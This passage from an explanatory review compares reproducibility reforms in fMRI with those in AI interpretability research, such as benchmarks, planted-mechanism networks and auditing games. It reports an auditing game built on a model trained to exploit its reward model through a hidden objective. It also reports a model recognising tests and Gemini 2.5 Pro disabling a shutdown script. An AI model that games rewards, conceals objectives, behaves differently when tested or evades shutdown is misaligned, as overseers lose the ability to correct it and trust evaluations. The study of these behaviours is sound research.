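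Journals also disagreed about what to require. According to Yeung, an editorial from the same year in another clinical imaging journal recommended a strict threshold for studies of very small brain regions. It accepted a more lenient threshold for studies that didn't need precise locations, and put more weight there on not missing real effects, because studies with fewer than 50 people per group usually have limited power to detect them.

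### Shared scans and missing maps

Sharing scans has led directly to the discovery of a flawed method. Eklund and colleagues could run millions of analyses of scans of people at rest only because laboratories had put the scans in a public collection. Their critics then used the same scans to check the results, and AFNI's developers showed that the bug had mattered less than *Cluster failure* suggested. Greve and Fischl used the collection's anatomical scans to test software that measures the thickness of the brain's outer layer, and also found too many false positives.

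A few large public collections were enough for this. Rechecking individual studies requires the data from each one, which researchers rarely provide. The Organization for Human Brain Mapping (OHBM, 2014) described access to the data behind most published papers as severely limited. One of its suggestions was to waive the charge for colour figures for researchers who shared their data.

*An assessment of the autism neuroimaging literature for the prospects of re-executability* (Hodge, Haselgrove and colleagues, 2021) examined 50 papers published between September 2017 and October 2018. Seventeen (34%) listed their data as available, three of them only on request. Most of the 17 had reused scans from public collections, while researchers who had scanned their own participants seldom shared anything. Researchers shared all or some of their detailed results for only seven papers (14%).

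The sample was small and drawn from one topic, and only 14 of the papers used fMRI with a task. Hodge and colleagues saw signs that the newer papers shared data more often, but a sample covering about a year can't establish a trend.

Sharing the full statistical map would help even without the scans. If a 2012 paper reported clusters at a threshold of 0.01, anyone with the full map could apply 0.001 instead and see roughly which results remain, although a permutation test would need each person's results. Nichols called it shameful that after 25 years researchers still published only pictures and tables of peaks, when geneticists routinely share a result for every gene or variant they test. In 2016 he was trying to persuade journal editors to make full maps standard.

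Funders can also require data sharing. Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump* reported in August 2016 that the US National Institute of Mental Health required or strongly encouraged most of the fMRI researchers it funded to deposit their data. The article also quotes Matthew Brett, an fMRI researcher at Berkeley, who thought scientists faced too few consequences for getting an analysis wrong. Shared data make errors easier to find, but someone still has to spend time looking for them.

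### Checklists and common pipelines

Researchers can repeat an analysis only if they know what the original team did. A committee called COBIDAS wrote guidelines for the Organization for Human Brain Mapping that list more than 100 items to report, covering seven areas of a study (OHBM, 2016).

The 50 papers that Hodge and colleagues examined appeared more than a year later, and their reporting was uneven. Forty-five named the software used to analyse the images, but only about half gave the version and one gave the operating system, both of which can alter the results. Three experienced raters judged that a skilled analyst could, or might be able to, repeat the image analysis in 80% of the papers and the statistics in 58%, but the raters did not try to rerun any of the analyses. Some papers in Yeung's survey also left out their cluster-defining threshold.

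So the guidelines had not made complete reporting normal by 2018. They may still have improved it, but neither survey made the same counts for papers from before 2016, so there is no baseline for comparison.

Two other projects try to make analyses more alike. The Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS) is a standard way to name and arrange the files from a scan, and fMRIPrep is a program that preprocesses scans with little input from the user. They save work and give researchers fewer chances to adjust settings until a result appears. But wide adoption would not by itself mean fewer false findings. Some of the 70 teams that analysed the same scans started from a version preprocessed with fMRIPrep, and this made no clear difference to whether they reported an effect.

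A shared pipeline also spreads any flaw to every laboratory that runs it, but one fix can reach all of them if they update their software.

### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result, so neither the researchers nor the journal has much reason to prefer a positive one.

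Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Some of the gap comes from which studies become registered reports. More than half of those in the comparison were replications, which researchers often run because they doubt the original result. Researchers may also choose the format for a risky hypothesis, since they can publish even if it fails. A fair test would randomly assign similar studies to the two formats. Still, a 96% success rate would be implausible for ordinary papers even if every hypothesis were true, because many psychology studies are too small to detect real effects that often.

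These were psychology papers, and an fMRI plan has to be far more detailed to have the same effect. Carp's experiment covered 6,912 ways to analyse one data set, with three options for the amount of blurring. A plan that fixed only the blurring would leave 2,304 ways. Preregistration also doesn't correct flawed software. A team that preregistered FSL's old default in 2015 would have followed its plan and still had an inflated error rate.

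Preregistration was also rare in the papers that Hodge and colleagues read. Two clinical trials had been registered, as medical research usually requires, but none of the other studies mentioned preregistration.

### Real effects that strict tests miss

All the statistical reforms so far aim to reduce false positives. *Cluster failure or power failure* (Noble, Scheinost and Constable, 2020) argues that the focus on false positives in *Cluster failure* is important but incomplete, because a method should also be judged by how many real effects it finds.

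Suppose a task raises the signal in a voxel by half as much as the response varies between people, and a study has 33 participants, the median in Yeung's survey. The table shows how often the voxel would pass each threshold, and how many participants the study would need for an 80% chance of passing it.

| Threshold | Chance of passing with 33 people | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
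| 0.01 | 71% | 41 |
| 0.001 | 41% | 62 |
| One in a million (Bonferroni, 50,000 voxels) | 3% | 126 |

In a region of 100 such voxels, about 71 would pass at 0.01 and 41 at 0.001. The stricter threshold might therefore break one broad patch into several pieces, each too small to count as significant. A researcher who moved from 0.01 to 0.001 without scanning more people would have fewer false positives but miss more weak, widespread activity.

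Permutation avoids part of this problem because it allows a threshold of 0.01 with an error rate near 5%, but it requires a larger minimum cluster size. Cox and colleagues discuss one simulated comparison of two groups of ten people at 0.01, in which permutation required clusters about five times as large as AFNI's method did. AFNI's smaller minimum came with an error rate of about 30%.

Asking a less specific question can also make effects easier to detect. *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*, a later study led by Noble, repeatedly drew groups from about 1,000 people who had done seven tasks to compare seven ways of testing for changes in the connections between brain regions. Only tests of whole networks or the whole brain had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect, and they had over 20% more power than tests of single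 connections or clusters.

The gain comes from adding up many weak effects, but the researcher loses precision about where they are. A test of the whole brain can show that a task changes the brain's connections without identifying any specific connection that changed. This is enough to establish whether a drug has any effect on the brain, but not which region it acts on.

### How many people a study needs

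Larger samples reduce the number of missed effects without allowing more false positives, but scanning is expensive and samples have grown slowly. Yeung cites a median of 28.5 people for studies published in 2015 and found a median of 33 in his own survey. Only 21 of the 388 studies he surveyed had more than 100 people.

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) argued that studies relating differences between people's brains to differences in traits such as intelligence or mental health need thousands of participants. In scans of about 50,000 people from three large projects, they found that most of these correlations were tiny, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 with 80% probability takes about 2,200 people for a single test at the 5% level, and considerably more after correcting for multiple tests.

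This result concerns correlations between people, though many readers took it as a criticism of small fMRI studies in general. An ordinary experiment compares two conditions within the same person. This removes most of the variation between people, and the effects are often much larger. A single test at the 5% level needs only about 34 people to detect an effect of the size in the table above.

Several replies argued for smaller samples even in research on individual differences. Rosenberg and Finn (2022) recommended better tasks and models tested on new people. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) found that models combining many brain measures could give replicable results for some traits with a few hundred people, because such models add up weak signals that are hard to detect one at a time.

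Researchers can also scan each person for longer. If a measurement has a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.3 with a perfectly measured trait will appear as 0.3 × √0.4, or 0.19. If more scanning raises the reliability to 0.8, the observed correlation rises to 0.27, and the number of people needed for a single test falls from about 215 to 105. Longer scans don't help if the true correlation is close to zero, and hours in a scanner may deter some patients, so the best balance between more people and longer scans depends on the question.

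## Which reforms interpretability research has adopted or proposed

Interpretability researchers have so far relied more on shared tests that score competing methods than on new software defaults or shared data. As of late 2026, they regularly use benchmarks, networks with a known mechanism, and contests to find a hidden flaw. They are still trying out replication groups, checklists and preregistration, and the most ambitious plans for reporting and reviewing are only proposals.

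### Benchmarks that score every method the same way

A benchmark fixes the networks, tasks and scoring rule in advance, so researchers can't choose a test that favors their own method. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which covers four tasks and four public language models. Researchers tune their methods on public examples, but the final score comes from a private test set.

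One part of the benchmark scores circuits. The software replaces all activations outside the circuit with activations from a different prompt and computes

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over the answer to the other prompt, and "nothing" is a circuit with no components. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 for nothing and 4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit with m = 9 would score 2, because it favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. That is welcome if the aim is to find components that help with the task, but not if the aim is to describe the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two figures over a range of circuit sizes: the average faithfulness and its average distance from 1. Random circuits were about 0.7 away from 1. The best methods were between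 0.00 and 0.18 away, depending on the task and model.

The other part tests whether researchers have found where a model represents a concept. To add 17 and 25, a person carries a 1 from 7 + 5, but 30 + 47 has nothing to carry. If researchers have found where a model stores the carried 1, copying what the model stores there from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

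SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons on these tests. For the answers to easy science questions, interventions on selected neurons had the expected effect 82% of the time in Gemma 2 and 85% in Llama 3.1, compared with 70% and 74% for SAE features. A method that uses the hypothesis to learn its directions did best overall, but for the carried 1 in addition problems it scored only 31% in Gemma 2 and 54% in Llama 3.1. These low scores could mean that the method missed the carried 1 or that the models add in some other way.

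*SAEBench* compares SAEs on eight measures, and its developers used it to test more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The Matryoshka design looked slightly worse than the others on the usual measures but was much better at keeping concepts separate. Researchers who compared only how well SAEs reconstruct activations would have rejected it.

SAEBench has become the usual test for new SAE designs, while MIB was adopted more slowly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a competition based on MIB attracted four teams with ten methods. The circuit teams improved their results by averaging several scoring methods and by dropping connections whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the data. But the gains were uneven, and on one Llama task the method that dropped unstable connections was 0.45 away from perfect faithfulness,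 compared with 0.09 for the best existing method.

### Networks with a planted mechanism

Nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 or Llama, so a high faithfulness score can't prove that a circuit is the right one. Researchers therefore test methods on networks whose mechanism they chose themselves. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A method fails the test if it can't find the program's steps in the compiled network.

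But compiled networks look very unlike trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more natural networks to work in the same way:

1. They assigned each step of the program to a component of the new network.
2. They replaced one step's value with its value from another input, in both networks, and trained the new network to produce the same output as the compiled one.
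3. They made similar replacements in components with no assigned step, and penalised the new network if its output changed.
4. They also trained it to give the right answers when they replaced nothing.

Without step 3, a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one component could do part of the calculation elsewhere and still pass. The collection now has 86 networks. On the first 16, a method that prunes connections one by one clearly beat one that selects whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, using circuits that people had worked out by hand, gave a much less clear result.

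Networks with planted mechanisms can expose a method that reproduces a model's behaviour but finds the wrong parts. Mueller and colleagues included one in their benchmark. Patching every connection individually gave the circuits that most faithfully reproduced GPT-2's behaviour on one task. On the planted network, the same method ranked the true connections above the others only 28% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. The two results come from different networks, but they are a good reason not to treat faithfulness as proof that a method has found the right parts.

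Step 3 limits these tests because it trains away any second pathway to the answer. A method could therefore recover every planted circuit and still fail on ordinary networks, where two complete pathways may produce the same output. Each InterpBench network also performs only one task, so it has too few features to test SAEs.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations built from known features. They treat passing as a minimum requirement, since an SAE design that fails when the features are simple directions is unlikely to work on a real model. One design improved its reconstruction by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features themselves.

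More recently, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used planted networks to test AI agents, which receive a circuit and have to work out what each component does. Because the programs vary, an agent is less likely to simply recite a published explanation.

### How a benchmark can mislead

Chanin, who had helped develop SAEBench, later audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). In one of its tests, researchers train a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, so that it confuses profession with gender. They then switch off the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin ran this test on artificial data and included a perfect SAE made from the true features. The perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test switched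 off 500 features instead of the usual 10, better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

Another measure was mostly noise at some settings. Its average score on one SAE was 0.094, but two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design from three random starts each. On several measures, a different variant scored best for each start, so a researcher who ran the comparison once would have attributed a chance result to the design. The most reliable test used 113 data sets, up from five in the original version, but it still separated similar SAEs poorly.

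A separate problem with faithfulness scores is that replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the circuit's inputs, so a circuit may score well because it works well with the altered inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four popular discovery methods. In 13.2–24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often on new prompts. Restoring some of the model's own signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors that the researchers had selected.

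The score was still free of this mistake in at least three quarters of the pairs, and some of the mistakes were small. Geng and colleagues' check is also imperfect. They counted matching answers, which can give a different result from comparing probabilities without either being wrong, and their count also involved replacing activations outside the circuit. But some mistakes were large. With zeros as the replacements, the score sometimes ranked another circuit above the one planted in an InterpBench network, although the other circuit matched 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers on average.

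A private test set prevents researchers from tuning a method to the test examples, but it doesn't help if the score rewards the wrong thing. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that deceives people without announcing it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum review that broadly supports DeepMind's approach, considers this the main risk in judging methods by proxy tasks.

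### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the supposed quirks of the software that scored its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective, using SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

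A game like this exposes methods that yield a plausible story about any model, because the organisers know the right answer. It is less useful for showing which tool helped a team succeed. The successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, and teams with a 50% chance of success would still win three games in a row one time in eight. A flaw that researchers plant on purpose may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident. To measure what SAEs add, organisers would have to assign tools to many teams at random and include some models with no hidden flaw to measure false alarms.

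In December 2025 Google DeepMind was still enthusiastic about SAE research of this kind, though it no longer considered the area neglected. Interpretability has also played a part in at least one real audit, where nobody had planted the answer. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Steering can disturb a model in unintended ways, so the 8% is convincing only when compared with the effect of steering in unrelated directions.

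### Reforms on trial

Machine-learning researchers have tried several reforms that psychologists and brain-imaging researchers used earlier. Most of these trials cover machine learning as a whole rather than interpretability specifically.

| Reform | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | Chance results and coding errors | A flawed method that gives the same output each time |
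| Publishing negative results | A method that works only in the cases people choose to report | A flawed method whose results look positive |
| Conference checklists | Missing code, settings and error bars | An unsuitable test that the paper describes in full |
| Preregistration | A metric or set of prompts that researchers chose after seeing the results | Flawed software, or a second explanation that fits equally well |

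Lan and colleagues describe Second Look Research as a group that aims to replicate interpretability and AI safety studies and publish the code in one place. Its replications will be most informative if they also vary the prompts, metrics and random seeds, because rerunning the original code on the original network should give the same result even if that result is wrong.

A workshop series called *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* has collected negative results since 2020, and DeepMind published its own disappointing results with SAEs. But many useful checks never become papers. Lan and colleagues mention a forum comment in which a researcher retested the well-known circuit for identifying indirect objects with a different method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Someone who reads only the original paper won't learn about this. Lan and colleagues blame incentives, since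 checking a small part of someone else's paper takes time and does little for a career.

Conferences can change habits more quickly. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) describes a 2019 programme at the NeurIPS conference that encouraged researchers to release their code. About three quarters of accepted papers came with code, up from about half the year before. NeurIPS introduced a checklist for every paper in 2021, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason. There is also no particular reason for a general checklist to include a question about testing on a randomised network, and leaving out that test is the most important omission for many interpretability methods.

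Workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 tried preregistration, in which reviewers assess a proposal before the researchers run the experiments. Preregistration is an awkward fit for interpretability because anyone can download a public network, try ten metrics in an afternoon and then register the best one, whereas collecting brain scans takes months and leaves records. A registered prediction would be more credible if it were about a network that nobody outside the organising team had seen, as in an auditing game.

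### Proposals for reporting and reviewing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report which behaviour they want to explain, which inputs and interventions the explanation should cover, and what kinds of explanation they considered. They should also report how much error the best explanation leaves, and how much that explanation varies with seeds, data and settings. Finally, the paper recommends comparing the result with suitable null models and stating whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal.

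If several explanations fit, researchers should report all of them. For the toy network with units A and B, researchers who tested only by switching units off would have to list "A alone", "B alone" and "both". In a large network, though, nobody knows how to list every explanation that fits, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves this problem to future research.

Méloux and colleagues argue that the steps take a manageable amount of compute, because researchers don't have to retrain the network, can reuse saved activations to measure uncertainty, and need only 20 null runs. This is convincing for probes but less so for slow methods, because a null test repeats the whole method each time. Twenty null runs would add 20 hours to a circuit search that takes one hour, but 40 days to SAE training that takes two days. Researchers could run the full test on a small model first, though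 the result might not carry over to a larger one.

A researcher following these steps can still choose a target that favours the explanation they prefer. Méloux and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't prevent this. They only require the researcher to state the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

Lan and colleagues propose a website for correcting research after publication. People could attach failed replications, partial results and criticisms to a specific claim or plot, and trace which other claims depend on it. If a result turned out to be wrong, everyone following a claim that depended on it would be warned. Frequent criticisms would gradually become guidelines that anyone could challenge. The site might preserve corrections that now get lost in chat servers, but only if people used it, and it had no users when Lan and colleagues described it in 2026.

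They also built a small tool that asks a language model whether a written explanation provides evidence on ten points, such as tests on new data and comparisons with null models. A sample explanation of a circuit passed eight and failed two, because it included no tests with several random seeds and no exploration of ties when removing components. The tool doesn't rerun the experiments, so a confident description of a badly designed test might pass.

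Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed that machine-learning conferences add a "refutations and critiques" track, which would give researchers a reviewed and prestigious place to show that an earlier paper was wrong. No major conference had such a track at the time. In experiments by Eriksson and Simpson, people believed a finding less when the contradictory report appeared in the same journal as the original, which offers some support for the idea. The track would not address flaws that nobody looks for, and conferences would need to guard against weak critiques that attract attention because their targets are famous.

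### Objections to formal standards

Some researchers think better methods will help more than better statistics, because saliency maps, probes and SAEs had different defects that need separate repairs. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the repairs were statistical, including limits on how much a probe can memorise, random baselines and tests on fresh data. One successful entry in the MIB competition supports them, since it worked partly by resampling the data and discarding unstable connections. Researchers also need a reliable test to recognise a better method. On the noisier SAEBench measures, a better method could easily score below a worse one that had a lucky random start.

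A second objection is that usefulness on real tasks is enough. If steering makes a model behave as intended, it may not matter whether anyone can correctly explain why. Google DeepMind's experience gives this view some support. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and thinks it could have progressed much faster by measuring success on practical tasks, because nobody knew how much a small gain in reconstruction mattered.

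Lan and colleagues answer that someone still has to define what counts as successful steering, and on which prompts. Méloux and colleagues add that a practical benchmark without a null or an estimate of uncertainty can produce spurious findings of its own, like the brain activity detected in a dead salmon. DeepMind's best examples do include tests that could have failed. Its researchers noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested confusion between two instructions rather than a wish to survive. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. If it had kept disabling the script, that would have been evidence against their explanation.

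The two sides disagree less than they seem to. DeepMind counts making a correct prediction about a model as a practical task, and Méloux and colleagues judge explanations by how useful they are for a stated purpose. They disagree mainly about how much statistical reporting should accompany a successful result.

The third worry is that standards will keep a young field from moving beyond its current ideas. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines can be minimal and open to revision, that general techniques such as patching will probably outlast particular tools, and that the field will be harder to organise once it is larger. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work.

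The audit of SAEBench shows that the worry is reasonable. Fourteen months after the benchmark appeared, Chanin advised researchers to stop using two of its measures. If conferences had required good scores on them, researchers would have had to design SAEs to satisfy faulty tests. The danger is much smaller if researchers only have to report a result, such as how their method performs on a randomised network. Any new method can meet that requirement, and readers can decide how much a poor result matters.
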